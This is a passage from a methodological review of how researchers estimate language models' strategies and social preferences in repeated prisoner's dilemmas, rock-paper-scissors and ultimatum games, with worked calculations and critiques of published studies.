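Each mismatch makes a rule 19 times less likely (0.95/0.05), so tit-for-tat's probability of 0.90 depends on only two rounds. Round 6 counts against always cooperate, and round 7 counts against win-stay-lose-shift. If ε is 0.165, which is realistic for some human samples, the same history gives tit-for-tat a probability of only 0.72.

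The exact definition of a rule also matters. *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Heller and Tubul, 2023) defines grim trigger by the previous round alone, so the rule cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after anything else. That version resumes cooperating in round 8 and matches nine rounds instead of six. A study should name and define each rule.

The shares and ε are not known in advance, so the software starts from a guess, computes posterior probabilities like these for every subject, and averages them to get new shares. It then resets ε to the expected fraction of mismatches and repeats until the estimates barely change. It helps to check the final ε before reading the shares, because a value close to 0.5 means that every rule fits about as well as a coin toss and the shares are meaningless.

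### The opponent that defects once

One of the first studies of language models in repeated games shows how much the results depend on the opponents. In 2023, Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that always cooperated and one that always defected, for ten rounds each, in addition to the player that defected once. They didn't use SFEM, but the defection rates they report are easy to compare with what each rule predicts.

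| Opponent | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay-lose-shift | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always defects | 90% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Defects in round 1 only | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

GPT-4's play fits tit-for-tat perfectly against the first two opponents but not against the third, where it fits both grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift. Its play against the opponent that always defects distinguishes these two rules, because win-stay-lose-shift would cooperate again after every round of mutual defection. Over the three games, grim trigger matches all 30 rounds and the other two rules match 22 each.

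Calling a model unforgiving requires this kind of comparison. *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* reports an experiment in which people identified strategies from records of play. They tended to infer punishment when several rules fitted equally well. Researchers who read game records may well do the same.

The estimate also depends on the prompt. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3. When they told it in advance that the other player would defect only once, it defected in all ten rounds. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study's lasting contribution is its choice of opponents.

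### Similarity scores instead of shares

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) made an early attempt to apply SFEM itself in *Nicer Than Humans*. They tested GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, ranging from 0 to 1 across opponents. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds against each opponent, at a sampling temperature of 0.7.

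The prompt showed the last ten rounds and running totals. Fontana and colleagues chose ten rounds after testing Llama 2 against an opponent that always defects. With the whole record in the prompt, Llama 2 learned to defect but drifted back to full cooperation by about round 50. With ten rounds it kept defecting, which the researchers considered the sensible response. Llama 2's estimated strategy therefore depends partly on the choice to show ten rounds.

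Llama 3's play was closest to grim trigger against every opponent. Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's play was closest to grim trigger against hostile opponents and closest to always-cooperate against opponents that cooperated more than about 60% of the time.

The researchers got these results by scoring each strategy from 0 to 1 in each game and averaging the scores over games. They note that the scores need not sum to one. In the standard mixture, every subject is assumed to follow some rule on the list, so the shares always sum to one, and an average of such shares would too. The scores are therefore better read as measures of similarity, and several rules can be similar to the same play. In the ten-round example, the simplest such measure, the fraction of rounds matched, is 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 for the five rules, which adds up to 3.5. A score of 0.6 for grim trigger thus doesn't mean that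 a language model played grim trigger in 60% of its games, and comparing it with the shares that economists report for people is a mistake.

Random opponents also make grim trigger hard to tell apart from always defect, because the two rules differ only until the opponent's first defection. If the opponent cooperates half the time, that defection comes in round 2 on average. The conclusion that the models play grim trigger where people would always defect is therefore based on about two rounds in a hundred. The evidence is better for Llama 3, which cooperated almost fully with an opponent that never defected and less than 30% of the time with every other opponent.

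### Strategies missing from the list

A strategy covers every possible history, so a single rule should fit a model's play against all opponents. Llama 2's best-fitting rule changed with the opponent, which suggests that neither rule was right. A player that cooperates if the opponent cooperated in at least seven of the last ten rounds would defect about 83% of the time against an opponent that cooperates half the time, and cooperate about 99% of the time against one that cooperates 90% of the time. Llama 2 behaved similarly, with its cooperation rising steeply when the opponent's cooperation rate was between 60% and 70%. SFEM has no category for "none of these", so it assigns such a player to the nearest listed rule.

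Reasoning models may need rules that are missing from lists made for people. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a reasoning model builds a picture of its opponent during play. Suppose such a model cooperates with an unconditional cooperator for 10 rounds, works out that defecting is safe, and defects for the next 20. Tit-for-tat matches only 10 of the 30 rounds. Win-stay-lose-shift matches 29, because it keeps defecting once a defection has paid off. The only mismatch is the first defection, so the estimate counts that move as an error, even though it reveals more about the model's strategy than any other move in the game.

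Research on simpler learning algorithms gives a reason to expect language-model agents to use strategies unfamiliar from human play. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports that Kasberger and colleagues found that these algorithms sustain cooperation through win-stay-lose-shift and a related cycling rule that people hardly ever use.

Economists disagree about which strategies to include even for people. Some hold that people follow a handful of fixed rules. Others agree that about 30% almost always defect but hold that everyone else plays "semi-grim", which almost always cooperates after mutual cooperation, almost always defects after mutual defection, and cooperates about 35% of the time if only one player defected. Heller and Tubul reanalyzed more than 150,000 choices by 1,734 participants, grouping players by their cooperation rates. Their results favor distinct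 types with moderate deviations from the fixed rules. About 20% of the players resemble tit-for-tat with an opening defection, a rule that the five-strategy list leaves out. But in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Romero and Rosokha (2023) had people specify their strategies directly, and a majority chose ones that randomize.

Adding a rule can change the estimates for rules already on the list. If we add semi-grim to the five rules in the ten-round example, with equal weights and the same ε, its posterior is 0.19 and tit-for-tat's falls from 0.90 to 0.74.

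Short games can't support estimates of many shares, so a longer list of strategies isn't always better. Anwar and Georgalos used six strategies, although the study they modeled theirs on used 24, and chose among several lists with a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. Scattered mismatches between the listed strategies and actual play may be real errors, but if the mismatches cluster after one kind of history, the list probably lacks a rule. For example, Rosokha and Romero (2017), in *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found that cooperation fell during long games because of strategies that look back further than one round, which the usual SFEM analysis may overlook.

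### What a mixture means for a single model

An estimated mix of strategies can describe differences between conversations rather than between types of player, as a preliminary experiment in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) shows. Mixtral, an open-weight model, faced an opponent that always cooperated. Its defection rate clustered around 20% in some games and 80% in others. Running SFEM on these games would give a mix of a cooperative rule and always defect, with an ε of roughly 0.2. But the same model produced both clusters, probably because the first few sampled moves entered the record and influenced the rest of the game. The mix is still useful for predicting what an opponent of Mixtral would face.

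At a sampling temperature of 0, a hundred runs against the same scripted opponent produce nearly identical histories, which can make the estimates look more precise than they are. If all the histories matched the ten-round example, SFEM would estimate 100% tit-for-tat, with ε and the standard errors all equal to zero. With ε held at 0.05, the odds favoring tit-for-tat over always cooperate would rise from 19 to 1 after one run to about 10^128 to 1 after a hundred, although the last 99 runs added no information.

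Dvorak warns that the default standard errors can be too small when a parameter is close to its limit, and recommends the usual remedy of resampling whole participants with all their choices. But resampling identical conversations gives the same data again, so the researcher has to resample whole prompt variants instead.

### People playing against GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos used SFEM on both the people and the language model in games between them. They had 180 people play against a fixed snapshot of GPT-5.2 and another 54 play against each other. Each person played seven games in which every round had an 80% chance of leading to another. Among the people who played GPT-5.2, those who couldn't chat with it cooperated in 49% of rounds, those who could chat once before each game in 84%, and those who could chat before every round in 85%.

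The table shows the estimated strategy shares for the human players. The last row gives the percentage of rounds that came after a defection in the same game.

| | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Human partner, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
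| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Two-round punishment | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |
| Error rate ε | 0.165 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| Rounds after a defection | 47% | 16% | 16% | 29% |

The clearest result is that always defect nearly disappears once people can talk to the model. From the last two columns, Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that people reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. That conclusion is less certain. The difference in tit-for-tat is statistically clear (p = 0.001), but the difference in always cooperate is not (p = 0.06). The five rules that open with cooperation have a combined share of about 95% in both columns, and they all prescribe the same moves until somebody defects. The split among them is therefore estimated from 16% of the rounds in one column and 29% in the other. The two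 groups also played at different universities and had chat windows of different lengths.

Even those percentages overstate how much we can learn from the data about grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Both rules keep defecting against a partner who keeps defecting, and their choices differ only after the partner cooperates again.

GPT-5.2's estimated share of tit-for-tat was 90% without chat, 47% with one chat and 64% with a chat every round. Its share of grim trigger in the same three conditions was 8%, 43% and 0%. Anwar and Georgalos attribute these differences to the histories GPT-5.2 faced rather than to a change in its strategy, noting that it opened with cooperation in at least nine of ten games in every condition. That is plausible, but opening moves don't show how a player responds to a defection. The chat is also part of the model's prompt, so a conversation about punishment may have changed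 how GPT-5.2 played.

Simple counts of who defected first are more convincing than the estimated strategy shares. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the person defected first in 99.6% of those. GPT-5.2 then punished for 2.4 rounds on average, longer than people did.

The tables also illustrate the problem with standard errors near a limit. In the games without chat, the two-round punishment rule has an estimated share of 0.000 with a standard error of 0.000, yet three stars mark it as significantly different from zero.

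### Opponents that switch strategy midway

An opponent with a fixed strategy may never produce the histories in which two strategies prescribe different moves, so one approach is to change the opponent's behavior during the game. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) first ran a tournament between language models and 240 classical strategies, and the models did about as well as the best classical strategies. In a second experiment, the opponent switched strategy midway, for example from cooperating to defecting. The best model took 3.7 rounds on average to adjust, compared with 5.4 for people.

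Only ten people took part, however, and the write-up is inconsistent. The introduction describes the models as slower to adapt than people, but the table of results contradicts this. According to the discussion, people cooperated more than the models after the switch, but the table shows that they cooperated less (62% against 67%). The experiment therefore can't settle whether models or people adapt faster.

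Quick adjustment to an opponent isn't evidence of a change in strategy. Tit-for-tat adjusts within one round when its opponent switches from cooperation to defection or back. Grim trigger reacts just as fast when a cooperator starts defecting, but never reacts when a defector starts cooperating. An experiment meant to distinguish the two should therefore include an opponent that switches from defection to cooperation.

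### Choosing opponents that separate the candidates

Dvorak recommends testing the estimator on simulated players who follow the listed strategies, to see whether it recovers the right shares. This takes little effort. For some mixtures, the estimator can't recover the shares however large the sample. If every player either always cooperates or follows grim trigger, and none makes errors, nobody ever defects and the two groups can't be distinguished. Games between copies of a cooperative language model have the same problem. GPT-4 never defected against itself in Akata and colleagues' experiment, so those games provide no evidence of how it punishes defection.

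With scripted opponents, the experimenter can count the rounds in which a rule mispredicts the model's move. In the table below, the model follows the first rule in each column heading without error, and the number shows how many of ten rounds the second rule mispredicts.

| Rounds in which the opponent defects | Tit-for-tat, always cooperate | Tit-for-tat, grim trigger | Tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift | Grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift |
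|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 9 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 only | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 7 and 8 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The last opponent is the most useful because it twice defects for two rounds in a row and then returns to cooperation. Whichever of the five standard rules the model follows, each of the others mispredicts the model's move in at least two rounds. Two mismatches give odds of 361 to 1 when ε = 0.05 but only about 26 to 1 when ε = 0.165, so noisier models need longer games or more of them.

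The opponent should defect in different rounds in different games. Otherwise, the experimenter can't distinguish a model's response to the opponent from a habit of defecting in, say, round 4. The record in the prompt also limits which strategies a model can play. If it contains only the last ten rounds and no totals, a model can't play grim trigger once the opponent's defection is no longer in the record.

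Scripted opponents don't respond to the model's moves, so a model that notices this has every reason to defect, even if it would cooperate with a partner who could retaliate. The set should therefore include some opponents that react, such as tit-for-tat with an occasional random defection. The random defections create histories in which the rules prescribe different moves, and the threat of retaliation keeps the game a repeated dilemma. Using the same set for every model also prevents differences between partners from affecting the comparison, which is one reason *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes fixed opponents.

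The estimator should assume that each subject uses one strategy against all opponents, so it should multiply the likelihoods across opponents before averaging over strategies. If separate fits for each opponent give very different estimates, as they did for Llama 2, the list of candidate strategies needs another strategy.

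## Conditional cooperation rates, trained classifiers and discovered programs

The list of candidate strategies limits how good a mixture estimate can be. Researchers can avoid using a list by measuring how often a model cooperates after each outcome, or by using software to search for a program that predicts the model's moves. Training a classifier on simulated play still requires a list, but the classifier labels each short game separately.

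### Four probabilities instead of a list

A memory-one strategy depends only on what both players did in the previous round. It consists of a probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes, plus a fifth probability for the opening move. In the table, CD means that the player cooperated and the other player defected. In most named strategies, every probability is 0 or 1.

| | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
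|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger (if the player makes no errors) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Generous tit-for-tat lies between corners. It cooperates with a small probability q after the other player defects, and always cooperates otherwise.

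The probabilities can be estimated from a game record by counting. In the ten-round example from the previous section, the opponent defected only in round 5 and the model only in round 6. The model cooperated all seven times it moved after mutual cooperation, defected after the one CD round and cooperated after the one DC round. There was no mutual defection, so the fourth probability has no estimate. The estimate for cooperation after CD comes from a single round, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.79. The record fits tit-for-tat and Forgiver equally well, because the two differ only after mutual defection. If Forgiver had been on the earlier list, the posterior probability of tit-for-tat would have been just under a half instead of 0.90.

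This problem is worse for more cooperative models, since their games rarely leave mutual cooperation. Scripted opponents help these models reach CD, but a model that never defects first won't reach DC or DD on its own.

### Setting the previous round in the prompt

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided the problem by writing the previous round's outcome into the prompt. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and 50 times what it would do after each of the four outcomes. The prompt called the actions L (cooperate) and R (defect) and never named the game. Each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. The table gives the percentage of cooperative answers.

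| | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Nearest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 | Win-stay-lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 54 | 100 | Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 | Generous tit-for-tat |

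The estimated cooperation rates are more informative than the strategy labels. Gemini's 42% cooperation rate after mutual defection is slightly closer to grim trigger than to win-stay-lose-shift. In a later experiment, Pal and colleagues labeled an almost identical set of estimates for Gemini as grim trigger.

They also give a 95% interval for each probability. When all 50 answers are cooperative, the interval is 93% to 100%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because four of the models ran at a sampling temperature of 0, so repeated calls added little information, and because the intervals don't cover variation between wordings. Some of Llama's apparent cooperation could also be a preference for a letter or position. L always meant cooperation and always came first, and Llama chose it in all 50 runs of a one-shot version in which the other models almost always defected.

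#### Equilibria, partners and rivals

A researcher who knows all the probabilities can calculate how a strategy would do against any opponent, including ones the model never played. Pal and colleagues used this to test for three properties. A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can earn more against it than the strategy earns against a copy of itself. It is a partner if it also cooperates fully with its copy. It is a rival if it never earns less than its opponent.

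In an endlessly repeated game, all five models' strategies were partner strategies. With a 1% chance of stopping after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's were still equilibria.

Forgiver shows why such a small change matters. Against an opponent that always defects, Forgiver cooperates in round 1, defects in round 2, and then cooperates again because round 2 was mutual defection. The defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. If there is any chance that the game ends after each round, defecting earns more than cooperating, because the 5 comes first. With a 1% chance, the defector's expected total is only 301, against 300 for cooperating, while with a 50% chance it is 7.3 against 6. Forgiver simply fails the test in both cases, so a study should report how much an opponent can gain as well as whether the strategy passes.

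Partner status is also fragile because it requires the probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation to be exactly 1. A player whose true probability is 0.98 would still cooperate every time in more than a third of 50-trial tests.

#### Changing the game

Theory and human experiments both suggest that players should become less tolerant of defection as the game becomes more likely to stop. Pal and colleagues told the models that the stopping probability was 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. After exploiting the other player, GPT-5 cooperated in 86% of runs at the lowest probability and 18% at the highest. Gemini opened with cooperation less often at higher probabilities. Claude played Forgiver throughout. Mentioning a stopping probability switched Llama to grim trigger, but the size of the probability made no difference.

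The results for GPT-4o and Gemini need some caution because the published tables disagree. GPT-4o's cooperation rate after mutual defection, at a stopping probability of 1%, is 34% in the raw counts but 82% in the table of inferred strategies.

In a second test, the payoffs were 10 for mutual cooperation, x for mutual defection, 10 + x for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Raising x makes cooperation harder to sustain. As x rose from 1 to 9, Gemini's first-round cooperation fell from 92% to 10%, and GPT-5's cooperation after mutual defection fell from 98% to 48%. Llama's cooperation after being exploited rose and fell without a clear trend.

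Claude again stuck to Forgiver, which defectors can exploit in this game. An opponent who always defects against Forgiver earns 10 + x and x in alternate rounds, for an average of 5 + x, so defecting earns more than cooperating once x is above 5. At x = 9, the defector averages 14 and Forgiver 4.5. Claude's strategy still won 12 of 15 tournaments between the five models' inferred strategies, in which nearly every competitor opened with cooperation.

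The prompt's wording could outweigh all of this. Adding "Maximize your own number of points" changed Claude's strategy from Forgiver to always defect, even though the prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points.

#### Two rounds of memory

Four probabilities are enough only if rounds before the last one don't affect the model's choice. When Pal and colleagues showed the models the last two rounds, Claude cooperated in every run after mutual cooperation, unless it had been exploited in the round before that, in which case it never cooperated. Llama's cooperation rate after being exploited ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the earlier round. A single memory-one probability would average over these cases. Two rounds of memory require 21 probabilities and three require 85, so adding more rounds soon becomes impractical.

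A model told that it has just defected may not answer as it would have after choosing to defect. The ten-round games that the models played against each other can't settle this, because they included almost no defections. Every model cooperated throughout when the prompt said "at least 10 rounds", and when it said exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, in the last round. The answers about exploitation and mutual defection therefore remain untested in actual play.

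### Pooled games can imitate a strategy

Counting from ordinary games avoids invented histories, but pooling the games can mislead. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *More at Stake*, studied how payoff size and language affect play. Their larger second version, retitled *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, breaks the four probabilities into three contrasts:

- reciprocity, the rise in cooperation when the partner cooperated last time
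- persistence, the rise when the player itself cooperated last time
- matching, the rise when both made the same move.

Each contrast averages over the other factor. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on the others, and win-stay-lose-shift scores 1 on matching and 0 on the others. The CD probability minus the DC probability, which researchers sometimes use to measure reciprocity, equals persistence minus reciprocity. All five models in *Payoff scaling* scored higher on persistence than on reciprocity, which suggests that they respond more to their own last move than to their partner's.

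Differences between games could also explain the persistence. Suppose a model always cooperates in half its games and always defects in the other half. In the pooled data, it cooperates 100% of the time after its own cooperation and 0% of the time after its own defection, so persistence is 1 even though the model never reacts to earlier moves. The study pools games in which the model was prompted to adopt a cooperative persona with games in which it was prompted to adopt a selfish one, and at ordinary payoff scales the choice of persona shifted Qwen3's cooperation by 68 points. Estimating the contrasts separately for each persona would show how much persistence remains.

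### Training a classifier on simulated players

For the first version of their study, Huynh and colleagues simulated 10,000 ten-round games against random opponents, 2,500 for each of four strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift). The simulated players made errors in 0% or 5% of rounds. The best classifier, an LSTM (a neural network that processes a sequence in order), was 98.4% accurate on simulated play.

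They then applied it, together with exact matching for the clear cases, to 1,800 games played by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in five languages and at three payoff scales. They kept only labels with confidence above 0.9, which covered about 90% of the 3,600 player records. The two conditional rules made up nearly half the labels, and "always cooperate" was more common than "always defect". The share of "always defect" roughly halved as payoffs grew from a tenth of the baseline to ten times it. In some comparisons, language mattered about as much as the choice of model, and models that did well in English often did badly in Vietnamese.

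Huynh and colleagues suggest that alignment training probably explains the surplus of cooperators. Their design can't show this, because every player was instructed to be either cooperative or selfish, with no neutral condition.

#### A label is not a fit

The 98.4% figure applies to games in which one of the four rules produced the moves. A language model may follow none of these rules, but the classifier must still divide 100% of its confidence among the labels it was trained on.

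The classifier's training data also fix its error model. If all the simulated players had a 5% error rate, a perfectly trained classifier would return the posterior from the mixture method, with equal starting weights and ε held at 0.05. If a model's moves then matched tit-for-tat in seven of ten rounds and each of the other rules in five, the two extra matches would be enough for a tit-for-tat label with 99% confidence. But a real tit-for-tat player with that error rate would deviate from the rule three or more times in only about 1% of games. High confidence therefore shows that one label fits better than the others, even if it fits badly. With a 20% error rate in the training data, the confidence for the same game would be 84%, which is below the cutoff.

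The second version reports that in 95% of the games labeled tit-for-tat and 97% of those labeled win-stay-lose-shift, the moves did not exactly match any rule. *Payoff scaling* therefore treats the labels as resemblances. It also counts the rounds that break the nearest rule, which requires no classifier. At the largest payoffs, this count averaged 2.0 rounds out of ten for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.4 for Grok 4.20.

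Leaving a rule out of the labels can also distort the shares of the others. The four labels don't include grim trigger, which is exactly what GPT-4o played in Pal and colleagues' baseline experiment. Against a partner who defects only once, grim trigger makes the same moves as win-stay-lose-shift, so the classifier would give a grim player that label. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* used the same four labels, so some of the GPT-4o play it labelled win-stay-lose-shift may be grim trigger.

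The accuracy figure is higher with random opponents than it would be for games between cooperative models. Unbroken mutual cooperation fits three of the four rules equally well, but it occurs in only about 15 of the 10,000 training games because the opponent cooperates at random half the time.

#### The evolutionary baseline

Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number shouldn't affect a rational player, but it can affect which rules spread through a population. In the baseline in *Payoff scaling*, 100 simulated players follow the four rules and occasionally copy one another. The probability that a player copies another's rule is

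1/(1 + exp(−b × payoff advantage of the other rule)),

with b set to 0.1 in the main version. Multiplying the payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying b by ten. With tiny payoffs, copying is almost random and all four rules coexist. With large ones, always defect takes over.

The language models showed the opposite trend. From a quarter of the baseline scale upward, 26% to 31% of their records resembled always defect, compared with 45% to 100% in the simulation, and none of 80 parameter settings reproduced the models' trend. *More at Stake* had described the models' higher defection at low stakes as consistent with game theory, and the second version's simulation weakens that reading. However, the simulation describes rules competing in a population, so it doesn't predict how the language models should behave, since each model is fixed and doesn't copy others. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok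 also account for most of the pooled trend.

### Searching for a program that predicts play

Both methods above limit in advance the form a strategy can take. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. Each program reads the latest moves and payoff, updates its memory, and assigns a probability to each possible next move. The search started from a program that plays at random. Programs scored higher if they predicted well on games not used to fit their parameters, and if they were simple, as measured by the number of operations and variables in their code.

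Each game of rock-paper-scissors lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 computer opponents. Seven opponents followed a simple pattern 90% of the time, and eight predicted the player's next move and played the move that would beat it. The human data came from an earlier experiment with 411 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B each played 20 games against each opponent, for 90,000 choices per model. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did and found the patterns sooner.

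The discovered programs predicted play better than an extended version of experience-weighted attraction, a standard behavioral model in which players learn from the payoffs of past moves. They matched a neural network on the data from people and GPT OSS and beat it on the data from the other three models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the simplest program that was nearly as accurate as the best one gave the model's actual moves a typical probability of 0.49, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Wang and colleagues chose this program using the evaluation games, so its score is slightly inflated.

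#### What the programs contain

Each selected program has one part that learns the value of each move from past payoffs and another that predicts the opponent's move. The programs for people and GPT OSS base the prediction on the frequencies of rock, paper and scissors. Those for the Gemini models use a 3 × 3 table of how often each move follows each of the three, and GPT-5.1's program bases its prediction on the opponent's last two moves. Wang and colleagues conclude that the three stronger models win more because they keep a more detailed model of the opponent.

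One of the simple opponents usually goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Over a long game it plays each move a third of the time, so the three frequencies don't help predict its next move, but the pattern shows up in the 3 × 3 table. The human program can beat this opponent in a different way, because its values depend on both players' last moves. It can learn that scissors tends to win after the opponent plays rock, without ever predicting that the opponent will play paper. So how much "opponent modeling" a program contains depends partly on how its code divides up the computation. Unlike the human program, all the language models' programs update the values of moves the player didn't choose, which could also contribute to faster learning.

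The models and people also played under slightly different conditions. The models' prompt contained every earlier round and included an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw each result and a running tally, but had to remember the sequence themselves. Some of the gap may be due to the models having a better record of play, rather than reasoning more deeply.

Wang and colleagues call the programs hypotheses, not accounts of what happens inside a person or a network. They fitted one set of parameters to all the people together because most had played only one game. The human program therefore describes an average player and could miss a minority who track patterns closely. Many other programs predicted almost as well, but most of the programs that fitted well for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro included opponent modeling, and nearly all included learning from payoffs.

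### Choosing a method

| | Conditional rates | Trained classifier | Discovered program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | About 50 calls per outcome and wording, or many games that reach every outcome | One short game per label, plus simulated games | Tens of thousands of choices |
| Readability | Five numbers | One familiar name | Code that takes some study |
| Strategy nobody listed | Visible if it depends only on the last round | Receives the nearest label | Can emerge from the search |
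| Uncertainty | An interval for each probability | Confidence that assumes one label is right | Accuracy on new games, but no interval for the program's structure |

Conditional rates are the best starting point for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They take little compute to estimate and are easy to check. Showing the model one more round of history tests whether conditioning on the last round alone is enough. Fifty independent calls estimate a probability near one half to within about 13 percentage points. The calls should cover several wordings, with the labels swapped.

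A classifier makes sense when the researcher has thousands of short games and wants a label for each. If the researcher only wants to know what share of subjects follows each rule, the mixture likelihood is better because it estimates the error rate from the actual data. A classifier should have a "none of these" category, based on how many rounds break the nearest rule, and the simulated opponents used to train it should behave like the ones the models actually faced.

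Program search is worth the extra effort when play depends on long histories, as it would if a model worked out its opponent's pattern and then exploited it. Like the other methods, though, it can't determine how a model responds to defection from games in which nobody defects.

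## Fitting social-preference parameters to choices

Strategy estimates describe how a player reacts to a partner, but not how much of its own payoff it would give up to change someone else's. Researchers measure that by fitting a utility function to choices between payoffs. Several published estimates for language models are unreliable, either because the parameters couldn't be identified from choices in the game or because the utility function didn't suit the game.

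### Two utility functions

For two players, the Fehr–Schmidt utility function is

U = own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0).

Envy, α, is the utility a player loses for each dollar they are behind the other player, and guilt, β, is the utility they lose for each dollar they are ahead. With β = 0.25, for example, getting $8 while the other player gets $2 has a utility of 8 − 0.25 × 6 = 6.5.

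Fehr and Schmidt assumed that guilt (β) is at least 0, below 1 and no greater than envy, as Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) explain in their review, *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*. A player with β above 1 would destroy their own money to reduce their lead. For example, at β = 1.5, a split of 8 for the player and 2 for the other is worth −1 to the player, while 2 each is worth 2. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 human estimates from 40 articles and found means of 0.467 for envy and 0.331 for guilt.

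Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's function uses a weight on the other player's payoff, like w in the first section, but lets it depend on who is ahead:

- U = (1 − ρ) × own + ρ × other, if the player is ahead
- U = (1 − σ) × own + σ × other, if the player is behind.

The Fehr–Schmidt function is the special case in which ρ = β and σ = −α. The Charness–Rabin function also allows a positive σ, which describes a player willing to help someone better off. In the earlier choice between 400 each and 375 for the chooser with 750 for the other, taking the second option requires a σ of at least 0.067, and no envy parameter of zero or more can explain it. In Charness and Rabin's own experiments, according to Capraro and colleagues, pure self-interest was consistent with 68% of the data, inequality aversion with 75%, and positive weights on both payoffs with 97%. A researcher who fits only the Fehr–Schmidt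 function may therefore misdescribe a model that favors larger totals.

### Envy from the lowest accepted offer

The ultimatum game gives a simple estimate of envy. Suppose the pie is 1 and the responder is offered a share s below one half. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s), because the proposer keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s. Rejecting is worth 0. At the lowest share the responder will accept, the two are equal, so

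α = s/(1 − 2s).

A responder whose limit is 0.1 has an α of 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. A limit of 0.3 gives 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

The formula assumes that we know the lowest offer the model would accept. If a model accepts an offer of 30% and rejects one of 20%, and nobody offered it anything in between, α could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.75.

At the extremes, the data give only an upper or a lower bound on α. If a model accepts every offer down to 1%, α is at most about 0.01 and could be zero or negative. If it rejects every offer below half, α has no upper limit. With whole-dollar offers from a $10 pie, the highest rejected offer is $4, so the estimate should be reported as "at least 2". With offers in steps of 1%, the same behavior would imply an α of at least 24.5. If a model rejects an equal split, no value of α can explain its choice, because neither player is ahead.

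### Guilt from two menus

To estimate guilt, we need choices in which the player can be ahead. Write payoffs as (own, other), and suppose a model chooses (8, 2) over (5, 5) in 40% of draws and (8, 6) over (5, 5) in 90%. The utility differences are

- (8 − 6β) − 5 = 3 − 6β for the first menu
- (8 − 2β) − 5 = 3 − 2β for the second.

In the logit model, choice precision λ times the utility difference equals the log-odds of the choice:

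- λ(3 − 6β) = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405
- λ(3 − 2β) = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 4λβ = 2.603, so λβ = 0.651. The second equation then gives 3λ = 3.499, so λ is about 1.17 and β is about 0.56. With 100 independent draws per menu, the standard errors are about 0.03 for β and 0.17 for λ, not counting any variation due to wording. For one-token answers, a higher sampling temperature would lower λ and leave β unchanged.

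#### Menus that can't identify guilt

Choices from some menus can't be used to estimate β. In a choice between (3, 7) and (5, 5), the player is never ahead. In a choice between (9, 3) and (8, 2), the player is ahead by 6 either way, so β cancels out.

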